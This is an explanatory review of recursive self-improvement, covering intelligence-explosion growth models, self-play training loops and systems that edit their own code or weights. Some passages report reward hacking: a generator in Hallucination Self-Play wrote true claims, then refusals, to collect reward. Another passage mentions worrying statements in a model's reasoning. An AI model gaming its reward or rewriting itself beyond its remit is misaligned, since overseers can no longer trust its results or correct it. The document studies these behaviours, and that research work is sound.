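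At r = 1.3 the formula gives infinite progress, which is impossible on real chips. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches the best that the hardware allows, and to reach zero at that limit. They argue that the limit is probably far off. By a rough estimate, a human brain performs 10²⁴ operations in the 30 years a person takes to become a productive adult, while the largest AI systems in early 2025 used almost 10²⁶ in training. If software could learn as efficiently as people do, that alone would be a hundredfold gain, or between six and seven doublings.

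Even with r below 1, software can improve quickly at first. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months before progress slowed noticeably. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden therefore add two quantities to the model: how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over, and how far the software is from its limits.

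### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r in a world where AI does all the research. The available estimates come from human research and compare how many times software efficiency doubled with how many times research effort doubled. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. For image recognition, Epoch measured effort by the number of people who had published in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If r were 0.8, each doubling of software efficiency would take 19% longer than the last, and if r were 2.4, it would take 33% less time.

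| Field | Epoch AI's central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling problems) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data an agent needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |

Most of these figures are above 1, which is the best empirical support the argument has. But they vary widely, and some of the fields resemble research on language models more than others. The image recognition figure also measures how efficiently one can train a system, whereas the model requires an estimate of how much research a fixed set of chips can produce.

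Eth and Davidson first raise the estimates to roughly 1 to 4, because efficiency leaves out other gains, such as better prompting, added tools and abilities that earlier systems lacked. They then lower them to roughly 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress took place while researchers were getting more and more computing power. At 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and at 2 it would take about 30% less time. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60%, provided AI can do all the research, the hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene. The adjustments are large compared with the distance from 1 and rest mostly on judgement, so I don't think the data can yet show whether improvement would speed up or slow down.

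Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's mix of human and AI research already sustains itself. In their data, the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources used for research have both tripled each year, which gives an r of about 1. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests and rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows 2.7-fold. For improvement to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from the productivity gains AI engineers report that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. They stress that the calculation is rough and that the figure has been rising, so the result doesn't rule out acceleration in the near future.

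### Whether research gets harder too quickly

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad doubts that anyone has justified the growth these arguments need. He responds to Bostrom and to David Chalmers, who defended a stricter version of Good's argument in 2010. Chalmers assumed that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could then build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. An intelligence explosion follows almost automatically from this assumption, but making the assumption is very close to assuming the explosion itself.

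One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Returns to research fell sharply, but this doesn't imply an r below 1. Research effort doubled a little more than four times over that period, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 20 times, so r was nearly 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures for computing hardware, but warn that they are probably too high because larger factories and practice in manufacturing also helped. The growth model already assumes that ideas become harder to find, and the dispute is about how quickly they do.

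Thorstad's evidence from chess, Go and weather prediction is harder to answer. If exponential growth in hardware brings only linear gains in performance, then twice as much computing power doesn't make a researcher twice as good. Eth and Davidson avoid this problem by defining a doubling of software as any change that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. That keeps the formula consistent, but the historical data aren't measured in those units. Twice as many copies may also produce less than twice as much progress, because some will duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

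Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis lacks support, which is weaker than saying it is false. Before 2024 there was little to measure. Estimates of r have since given its defenders better support than Chalmers's assumption, but much of the doubt remains because the evidence fits values of r both above and below 1.

### Computing power and other bottlenecks

Even with a high r, progress is limited if some part of the work can't be sped up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up all but 20 of them. If the other 80 days of work go ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days. If they go a thousand times as fast, it still takes just over 20. When 20% of the work can't be sped up, the whole project can go at most five times as fast.

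The same limit applies to software. Cunningham and colleagues describe an algorithm with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computing power, then even reducing the first part's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress may accelerate while AI improves that part and then stall, a pattern they call a "growth spurt". They think AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new network designs.

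But the share that can't be sped up may shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks and lets the share that only people can do fall as AI improves. By the arithmetic above, a fall from 20% to 10% would raise the maximum speed-up from fivefold to tenfold. Eth and Davidson add that researchers would move to whatever AI couldn't do. This would ease a shortage of people but wouldn't shorten an experiment that has to run for three months.

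Experiments are the most disputed bottleneck, because they need computing power as well as ideas. A laboratory with enough chips for 100 large experiments a month could still run only 100 if it had a million AI researchers, and the dispute is over how much more it could learn from them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for computing power. If it substitutes well enough, an r above 1 is sufficient, as in Eth and Davidson's model. Otherwise, each improvement would have to make the next one so much easier that even a fixed staff of people would produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

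They used the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company's ratio of computing power to researchers rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. The more easily the company can replace one with the other, the more the ratio rises. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and below 1, each is of limited use without the other.

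| What Whitfill and Wu count as the computing input | Elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|
| Total computing power for research | 2.58 |
| Number of experiments close to the size of the leading models | −0.10 |

The first estimate allows an explosion, and the second, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, would block it. They differ because computing power got much cheaper but the leading models grew even faster, so an experiment at nearly their size became more expensive. It isn't clear which way of counting is right. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, and Eth and Davidson infer from this that small experiments can often replace large ones. They also expect more efficient software to reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve the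 leading models as much as the experiments, so the number of experiments at nearly full size stays the same.

Their data can't settle the matter. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The assumption comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its computing power for research and development that year on experiments, and only 10% on final training runs. The two figures may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the result, but a ratio that changed over the years could make both estimates wrong.

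Training time is another limit. The largest systems take months to train, and a laboratory can't use a successor until its training is finished. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit within 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit within eight months. Gains used this way can't also make the systems more capable, so this bottleneck would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

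The supply of chips can also grow, because companies can spend the revenue from more capable AI on chips. That would loosen the bottleneck in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model but expect it to work more slowly than the software loop, since it depends on sales, investment and construction.

### Weak and strong recursion

Some recent writing on AI policy distinguishes two things that people call recursive self-improvement. In one, weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. This is common in the history of technology. Smiths used iron tools to make better iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers use software to write software. AI research has worked this way for years. For example, Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found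 improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened. People don't do it either, since each generation builds on the knowledge of the last but doesn't design better brains for its children. Good's argument and the model with r describe strong recursion, because they assume machines do all the design work. A company whose researchers choose the goals and hand the programming to AI is an example of weak recursion, even if its progress speeds up a great deal.

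The distinction between weak and strong recursion concerns who directs the work, and r concerns whether improvement keeps its pace, so any combination is possible. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed staff of 1,000 people who choose every project, and AI carries the projects out. If its software doubles in quality after 12 months, then after another 10, then after another 8, its improvement is self-sustaining while this pattern lasts, even though the recursion is weak. Suppose a second laboratory employs nobody, and its AI designs each successor alone. If its doublings take 4 months, then 5.4, then 7.2, its improvement is slowing down even though the recursion is strong.

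## Language models trained on problems they set themselves

Both laboratories are hypothetical, but researchers have measured the gains over several rounds of a smaller loop, in which a language model writes problems, trains on its own attempts to solve them, and then writes new ones. A model that trains on a fixed set of problems, like the one Khatri and colleagues studied, may level off once it has learned most of what it can from those problems. One that writes its own problems might avoid this limit and keep improving without new human data.

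### How Absolute Zero trains

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single language model in two roles. As the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input for it. As the solver, it answers a question about the program and input, and Python determines the right answer.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list, and chooses the input [3, 4, 1, 6].

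1. Check. Python runs the program twice. Both runs return 52, so the problem joins the training pool. A program that crashes, uses certain risky packages or returns different outputs does not.
2. Solve. The solver sees the program and the input but not the output. Suppose it makes eight attempts, and two of them arrive at 52.
3. Reward. A right answer earns the solver 1, a wrong answer in the right format −0.5, and a badly formatted answer −1. The proposer's reward depends on r̄, the share of attempts that succeeded. It is 1 − r̄, unless r̄ is 0 or 1, in which case it is 0. Here r̄ is 0.25, so the proposer earns 0.75.
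4. Update. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to raise both rewards.

Once the solver gets a problem right seven times in eight, the proposer's reward for it is only 0.125, so the proposer does better with a harder one. The reward is highest for a problem that the solver almost never gets right. One success in eight, for example, gives a reward of 0.875, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty.

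The same program can also be used for a reverse question, where the solver sees the output 52 and has to find an input that produces it. [4, 6] is as correct as the original list, because Python checks each answer by running the program on it. In another type of problem, the solver sees example inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program.

### Majority votes, human answers and games

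R-Zero, also from 2025, replaces Python with a vote. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, explain that it starts with two copies of one language model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. Training alternates between the two. The Solver answers each question several times, and s is the share of its answers that agree with the most common one. The Challenger's reward is

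min(s, 1 − s)

minus a penalty if the question closely resembles others in the same batch. The reward peaks at 0.5, when half the answers agree.

Suppose the Solver is asked in words for the sum of even squares and answers ten times. Five answers are 52, three are 46 and two are something else. The Challenger earns the maximum reward of 0.5, and the Solver trains with 52 as the right answer. If 46 had been the answer given five times, the Solver would have trained on 46, and nothing in the loop would have revealed the mistake. The Challenger also learns to produce questions on which the Solver's answers disagree, and the most common answer is probably least reliable on those.

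SPIN, from 2024, is another method its developers call self-play, but it needs human answers throughout. Each new version of the model learns to tell human-written answers from the previous version's. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN converges to the distribution of the human data, so its improvement has the same kind of end point as a GAN's. SPIRAL instead has a model play simple two-player games against itself, in the hope that the skills carry over to other reasoning. The rules of the game determine the winner, as in Go.

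### How much the models gained

Zhao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero on coding and mathematics problems written by people, none of which it had trained on. The scores are averages across the two subjects.

| Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
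| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |

Among the coding models, the larger ones gained more. On problems like those in training, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest seemed to have levelled off. The 7-billion-weight model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, though it had practised only on programs.

That model also scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size trained on human-curated problems, but the two started from different base models. The earlier one, Open-Reasoner-Zero, was a general Qwen model trained on 57,000 curated problems, and it scored 48.6. Starting from the same general model, Absolute Zero scored about 46.8. Starting from the coding model, Absolute Zero scored 50.4, while the best method that used human problems scored 44.3. Self-written problems can therefore produce results comparable to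 human ones, but which kind produces the higher score depends on the starting model.

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to using software tools. A generator writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call, for example a call to a flight-booking service with the right date filled in. A solver then has to produce that call. Scores rose by 92.5% relative to the base model, an increase that would turn a score of 20% into 38.5%. Acikgoz and colleagues found that the two roles needed separate weights, whereas Absolute Zero uses one set for both. They also found that the solver's progress didn't last if the generator stopped adapting to it.

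### Why the problems become repetitive

R-Zero typically stops improving after three rounds, and its performance then stays level or gets worse. Li and colleagues traced this to repetition in the questions. The Challenger was returning to questions from earlier rounds, which R-Zero's repetition penalty did not detect because it only compares the wording of questions within one batch. The Challenger was also writing questions that were worded differently but needed the same reasoning. For example, one might ask how many chickens and rabbits a farmer has, given the number of heads and legs, and another might ask about vehicles and wheels. The penalty therefore kept falling during training, as though the questions were becoming more varied.

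Li and colleagues' own system, R-Diverse, keeps a record of past questions and penalises the Challenger for asking similar ones. To compare the reasoning rather than the wording, a second language model translates each question into a program, and a third model measures how similar the programs are. About 30% of the Solver's training data comes from earlier rounds, so that the Solver doesn't lose old skills. Li and colleagues compared the methods on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights.

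| Method | Mathematics average | Average including general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.6 | 27.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 33.6 |
| SPIRAL | 47.0 | 34.2 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 34.6 |
| R-Diverse, 3 rounds | 50.7 | 36.3 |
| R-Diverse, 5 rounds | 52.6 | 36.7 |

R-Diverse provides the best evidence of sustained gains among these systems because it was still improving after five rounds, though by less each time. In mathematics, the first three rounds added 8.1 points, or 2.7 per round, and the next two added 1.9, or slightly less than 1 per round. If each round's gain were a constant fraction of the previous one, that fraction would be about 0.67 and the score would level off near 54. For the average that includes general reasoning, the fraction is only 0.36. These estimates are rough because they come from a single series of tests. The runs were also short, with 15 Solver training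 steps per round.

Training on simple games improved performance in mathematics slightly more than training on Absolute Zero's programming problems did. Some of the gain may therefore come from bringing out abilities the model already had, a possibility also raised in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new ones. If so, the gain would run out however varied the problems were.

Human examples can make the problems more varied. Yu and colleagues had several language models write 1,000 questions each and estimated how many distinct kinds the questions covered. Without examples, GPT-5.5 covered about 11 kinds and DeepSeek-V4 about 12. When the questions drew on a whole set of 175 human-written instructions, the number rose to 29, more than the 20 kinds in the human set. Other ways of using the examples helped less. A few human examples may therefore add a lot of variety, but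 this is still help from people.

### Filtering problems and anchoring rewards

Repetition slows a training loop down, but some loops fail completely. Chen and colleagues' survey describes collapse as the default in self-play unless developers control which problems enter training and tie the rewards to something outside the model. This claim is based on *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that avoiding collapse depends mainly on controlling the problems.

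Pu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to predict the output of Python programs it had written. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice, while in others any readable proposal could enter the training pool. They also varied the rewards. As solver, the model earned its reward either for matching Python's output or for agreeing with its own other answers. Its reward as proposer depended on how often the solver failed, judged by either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed.

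A repeat of the experiment used a small artificial language with 15 operations, in which every valid program gives exactly one whole number. Before training, the model scored about 14% on the Python task and 53% on the one in the artificial language.

| Filter | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for matching | Python task | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Python's output | Python's output | 71% | 61% |
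| Yes | Python's output | Its own other answers | 67% | 63% |
| Yes | The proposer's claim | Its own other answers | 67% | 60% |
| No | Python's output | Python's output | 0.2% | 50% |
| No | The proposer's claim | Python's output | 0.6% | 58% |
| No | Python's output | Its own other answers | 0.2% | 38% |
| No | The proposer's claim | Its own other answers | 0.7% | 18% |

(For the artificial language, its own interpreter takes the place of Python.)

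With the filter, even a solver that never learned the right answers performed nearly as well as one that had. Every run on the Python task collapsed without the filter, but in the artificial language only the solvers that learned from their own agreement did. Those with a reliable reward stayed near their starting level.

A reward for agreement fails because unanimous answers receive the full reward whether or not they are right. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are "0" and one is the correct 52. Each "0" receives 15/16 and the correct answer receives 1/16, so training makes "0" more likely. Once all 16 answers are "0", each receives 1, leaving no signal to change. Within about 200 steps, the solvers in the unfiltered Python runs were giving almost unanimous answers that were almost always wrong.

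*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and colleagues, 2025) studied training on majority votes. Pu and colleagues cite it as evidence that models which reward themselves are often unstable. In their own unfiltered runs, such training collapsed faster when they used Python's output to judge the proposer. They suggest that the proposer then wrote cleaner programs, which made the solver's answers converge more easily. A reliable signal in one part of the loop therefore doesn't necessarily make the whole loop more reliable.

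The solvers that learned from Python's output failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the training pool filled with programs whose output varies between runs, such as one that prints an unordered set of words. A solver can predict a valid order and still get no reward because Python printed a different one. Rewarding a solver for matching Python's output is useful only if the problem has one definite answer.

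Pu and colleagues also let the filter admit a fraction of the bad programs. When it admitted 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at 20%, then 0.4% at 40%, so someone watching only the test results would have had little warning of the collapse. In another run, they introduced the 5% leak after 150 steps, and accuracy later fell to 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict filter. The same leak had barely lowered test accuracy when it was present from the start, so results may differ a good deal from run to run.

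The strict filter prevented collapse, but it didn't keep the model improving. With Python rewards for both roles, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, gained more slowly from old problems until about step 440, and then stopped improving. When both roles relied on the model's own answers, fewer than 1% of the proposals late in training were suitable for the pool. Pu and colleagues suggest adding problems from outside at regular intervals, which would bring back a human input that self-play was supposed to remove.

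These results come from one small model and two narrow tasks, so they don't show that a strict filter is always enough. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which training on code collapsed even though the reward was reliable. The filter also depends on something outside the model, because it uses Python to check which programs are valid. Every stable run therefore still relied on an outside check, even when the solver's reward didn't.

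### Self-play where nothing can check the answer

Many kinds of problem can't be checked by anything like running a program twice. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write false claims about a document and a detector to spot them. The generator got a higher reward when the detector missed its claims. It soon learned to write true claims, which the detector rightly didn't flag, and was rewarded as if it had fooled the detector.

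Yang and colleagues then rewarded the generator only if its answer left out the known correct answer to a question or mentioned a name that was not in the document. The generator then produced refusals and empty answers, which were neither true nor false, so they had to penalise those as well. People had also labelled the detector's initial training examples. In each case, people noticed the reward hacking and changed the objective, so the loop did not correct itself.

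A language model can also judge the answers. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. GPT-5.1 picked the better answer 54% of the time, little better than guessing, and 75% when given a written list of criteria. A solver trained against such a judge might mostly learn to write longer and more confident answers.

A model can also practise on problems that Python can check to prepare for one that Python can't. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights a single hard programming problem and no way to test its solutions. The model wrote simpler related problems, each with a program that solved it, and trained on those. If the target problem asked for the largest common divisor of certain groups of numbers, for example, a simpler one might ask how many numbers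 in a list each divisor divides.

The share of correct solutions to the target problems rose by 35 percentage points, a large gain for a model that had no feedback on those problems. But Yoshiyama and colleagues had chosen problems that the original model solved at least once in 512 attempts, and the method didn't help with problems the model almost never solved. For each target, training stopped once progress had levelled off. The result shows that practising on problems it wrote can make a model's rare successes common, but not that the model could learn to solve problems far beyond its original ability.

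### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" in the subtitle of *Absolute Zero* means that people supplied no problems or answers for the reinforcement learning, though they still supplied most of the other inputs.

| Input | What people supplied | What the loop did itself |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Both reward formulas and the penalties for bad formatting | Nothing |
| Data or environment | The text and code used to train the base model, Python, the types of problem and one example program | Wrote all the other problems |
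| Network design and learning rule | The base model's design and the reinforcement learning algorithm | Nothing |
| Settings | The instructions for each role, the batch size and the size of the weight changes | Adjusted the difficulty of the problems |
| Computing power | All of it | Nothing |
| When to stop and which version to keep | The length of each run and the choice of version | Nothing |

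The example program only returns its input, and Zhao and colleagues say the loop could have started without it. The base model matters far more. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, but a language model with random weights couldn't write a valid program or follow the instructions. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the coding model started 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead, so its extra training on code seems to have helped it learn more from the same loop.

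The objective measures only how difficult the problems are and whether the answers are correct, so a solver can earn the full reward for a correct answer whatever it writes in its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying statements in its reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment", and they recommend further work on safety.

Absolute Zero writes the problems it learns to solve, a step that AlphaGo Zero did not automate. By the definitions used so far, this is partly procedure-level improvement, because the system changes its own training tasks. The learning rule and the formulas that determine which tasks are worth proposing remain fixed.

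### What steady improvement would look like

Five rounds are too few to show whether a loop will level off. Suppose the first round adds 2 points.

| Gain ratio | Total gain after 5 rounds | Total gain after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 25.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 |

The totals for ratios of 0.95 and 1 are one point apart after five rounds but more than 14 apart after 20. A convincing experiment would therefore run for dozens of rounds, use the same computing power in each, and be repeated several times. People would have to fix the rewards, the filter and the number of rounds in advance, because otherwise the improvement might come from their adjustments or from picking the best version.

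Scores on a fixed set of questions can't go above 100%, so even a model that kept improving would seem to level off. Researchers could instead measure the hardest problems it solves reliably, using new problems from people who had no part in the training. They would also need to check whether it solves problems that the base model fails even with thousands of attempts. If it did, and the difficulty it could handle kept rising by similar steps for 20 or 30 rounds, that would be strong evidence against a nearby ceiling, though not against a distant one.

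## Systems that rewrite their own code or learning rules

Absolute Zero chose its own practice tasks, but people had fixed how it learned from them. Other systems change the learning rule, the program around a language model, or the model's weights. A higher score after such changes doesn't show that improvement can sustain itself. A coding agent might double its score over 50 edits because it had 50 attempts, without getting any better at editing. If improvements get harder to find, a system can keep improving at the same rate only if it also gets better at finding them.

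### A test for getting better at improving

Researchers can test this by treating the old and new versions of a system as rival improvers.

1. Give both the same program to improve, for a kind of task that neither has worked on.
2. Give both the same budget, such as 50 edits and a fixed amount of computing power.
3. Score the resulting programs on problems that neither improver could see.
4. Repeat this several times and compare the average gains.

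Suppose the old version raises the program's score from 40% to 50%, and the new one raises it from 40% to 52%. The new version is 20% better at improving programs of this kind, because it gains 12 points instead of 10. Both versions have to start from the same program, because a program that is already good is usually harder to improve.

A system that passes this test can still slow down. If each improvement takes 30% more work to find than the last and the improver gets only 20% better every cycle, the gain ratio is about 0.92, and each improvement takes longer than the one before. The returns to research depend on the same two rates. But a system that never passes can keep improving only while its original improver keeps finding changes.

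### A learning rule that a machine discovered

In most reinforcement learning, people write the formula that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh and colleagues at DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) replaces much of that formula with a neural network. This network takes the agent's actions, predictions and rewards as input and outputs targets. Gradient descent then moves the agent's policy and predictions towards those targets.

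Many agents trained in this way on 57 Atari games. Meanwhile, an outer process estimated how small changes to the rule network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusted the network to increase those rewards. People had not assigned a meaning to some of the agents' predictions, so the rule also determined what the agents should predict.

New agents trained with the finished rule outscored earlier methods on the Atari games. They also beat leading hand-designed methods on ProcGen, a collection of games not used to discover the rule. A second rule, discovered using 103 environments, generally did even better on unfamiliar tasks.

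If we treat the learning rule as the improver and the agent as the thing it improves, the new rule passes the test, because it made agents better at games that were not used to discover it. But there was only one round of discovery, and the new rule did not help find a better rule. People chose the games and the objective, designed both networks, and wrote the outer process that adjusted the rule.

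Adding a third process to learn the outer one would only move the fixed part up a level, and so would every process added after that, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents*. The alternative is a system that can edit the part of itself that makes the edits.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, rewrote its own problem-solving rules but depended on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules, according to a survey by Ren and colleagues. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of itself once it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests.

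The system works on a coding agent, a program that gives a language model programming tasks and tools such as a file editor. It keeps an archive that starts with one simple agent and grows over repeated rounds.

1. Choose a parent. A fixed rule picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. Find a weakness. A procedure that people wrote examines the parent's code and past results, and produces an instruction for a change.
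3. Edit. The parent carries out the instruction on a copy of its own code.
4. Benchmark. The new agent attempts a few programming tasks, and a larger set if it does well enough.
5. Keep or discard. Agents that still work join the archive, and the system discards the rest.

A new agent can stay in the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later agent may build on its idea.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, which come from real software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. About two thirds of the gain carried over to the full benchmark, where most tasks were unseen. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

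The system changed the agent's code, but not the language model's weights, the benchmark, or how it chose parents and maintained the archive. It also could not change the procedure that produced the instructions.

The developers also tried a version in which the first agent made all the edits, and that version improved less. This suggests that later agents were better editors, at least of coding agents. One would expect this because editing a coding agent is a programming task, so an agent that got better at something unrelated, such as writing poetry, would not have the same advantage.

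### When the editor can edit itself

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore put the task agent and its editor into a single program, a hyperagent, and let the editor rewrite itself as well as the task agent. The system worked on two tasks at once. It predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper, and it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning.

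During the run, the robot had to walk forward. For the final evaluation, the hyperagent had to write a reward that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The hyperagent's score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 after 100 rounds, but reached only 0.213 when the original editor made all the changes. The system improved at the procedure level by adjusting the reward, and its editor improved too.

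They then ran a test very close to the full one. Each editor had 50 rounds to improve a program that graded solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The editor could not change itself during those rounds. The program's score was the share of its grades that matched those of human experts. The table shows the median gain over five runs, grouped by what the researchers carried over from the earlier tasks.

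| Carried over from earlier runs | Gain in 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Only the hyperagent's task agent | 0.10 |
| Only the hyperagent's editor | 0.62 |
| Both parts of the hyperagent | 0.63 |
| A Darwin Gödel Machine agent, from a version that people had adapted to the earlier tasks | 0.00 |

This is the best evidence so far that a system can get better at improving things in general. The editor had added a way to track scores across versions and a memory to store its conclusions. In one entry, it recorded that its latest paper reviewer was accepting 94% of papers, and it later planned stricter criteria.

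But the size of the gain is misleading, because the starting program scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, and an editor could gain a great deal at once by fixing that. In a longer comparison, each system ran for 200 rounds and its editor could keep changing. The experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and the inexperienced ones 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The inexperienced hyperagents had made up most of the head start that experience from other tasks gave.

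An experienced editor also improved a grading program that people had already built well, raising its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. This test avoids the formatting problem, but it compares the result only with the human-built program, so it doesn't show whether an inexperienced editor would have done as well. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

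### The ignition test in AI research

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* applies the test to work that matters more for Good's argument. Its system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that improves machine learning code, search algorithms and the programs around language models. A new version replaces the current one only if its solutions score higher on hidden data.

In an eight-day run, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. AIDE² accepted two rewrites in one further run and four in another. The changes resembled ordinary engineering. The final agent switches between five strategies to avoid getting stuck on one. It also gives the language model a short summary instead of the full history, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter.

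On four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the human-built one. But on two of them, the version from step 47 beat the final one, so the last two accepted rewrites raised the grade without improving the agent on every benchmark.

The human-built agent made all the edits in this run, so repeated success did not show that the new agents could edit well. To test this, the researchers ran what they call an ignition test. The agent from step 47 was the editor in three runs of 50 steps each, and the human-built agent was the editor in three more runs from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the new editor and 0.782 with the human-built one.

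The new editor got close to its final level after about 20 steps, while the other took about 40. That would be a real gain in speed if it held up, but *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* treats the result as inconclusive because the runs varied so much. Both editors also ended near the original run's 0.778. There may have been little left to gain on these tasks. If so, even a much better editor could not have finished far ahead.

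### Changes to the language model

Hyperagents and AIDE² use language models that people trained. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, affects how the next model is trained. It uses Gemini models to write variants of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. Chen and colleagues cite it as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

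One of those discoveries sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which produced the 1% cut in training time that Whitfill and Wu mention. If every cycle cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 cycles, and the developers said a cycle takes months. A faster training run doesn't make the resulting model better at finding further speedups. The developers did not report testing whether a Gemini model trained with the faster calculation made AlphaEvolve better at finding improvements.

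A language model can also change its own weights without training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model access to its weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems, and a limited number of trial runs. They blocked gradient descent, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning and write code to make it.

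The model often found the right result but then failed to stop. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit. Its best edit added 0.5 to the same internal setting in every layer of one type. Fewer answers then reached the limit, and accuracy on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers per problem, rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

The model could also partly repair a damaged copy of itself. After the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight table in the copy, it solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged model found the table by looking for unusually large weights, then limited the size of the weights in that table and 19 others. The copy then solved 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Changing only the damaged table would have brought it back to 55%. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. One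 with 9 billion weights went from 47.5% to zero.

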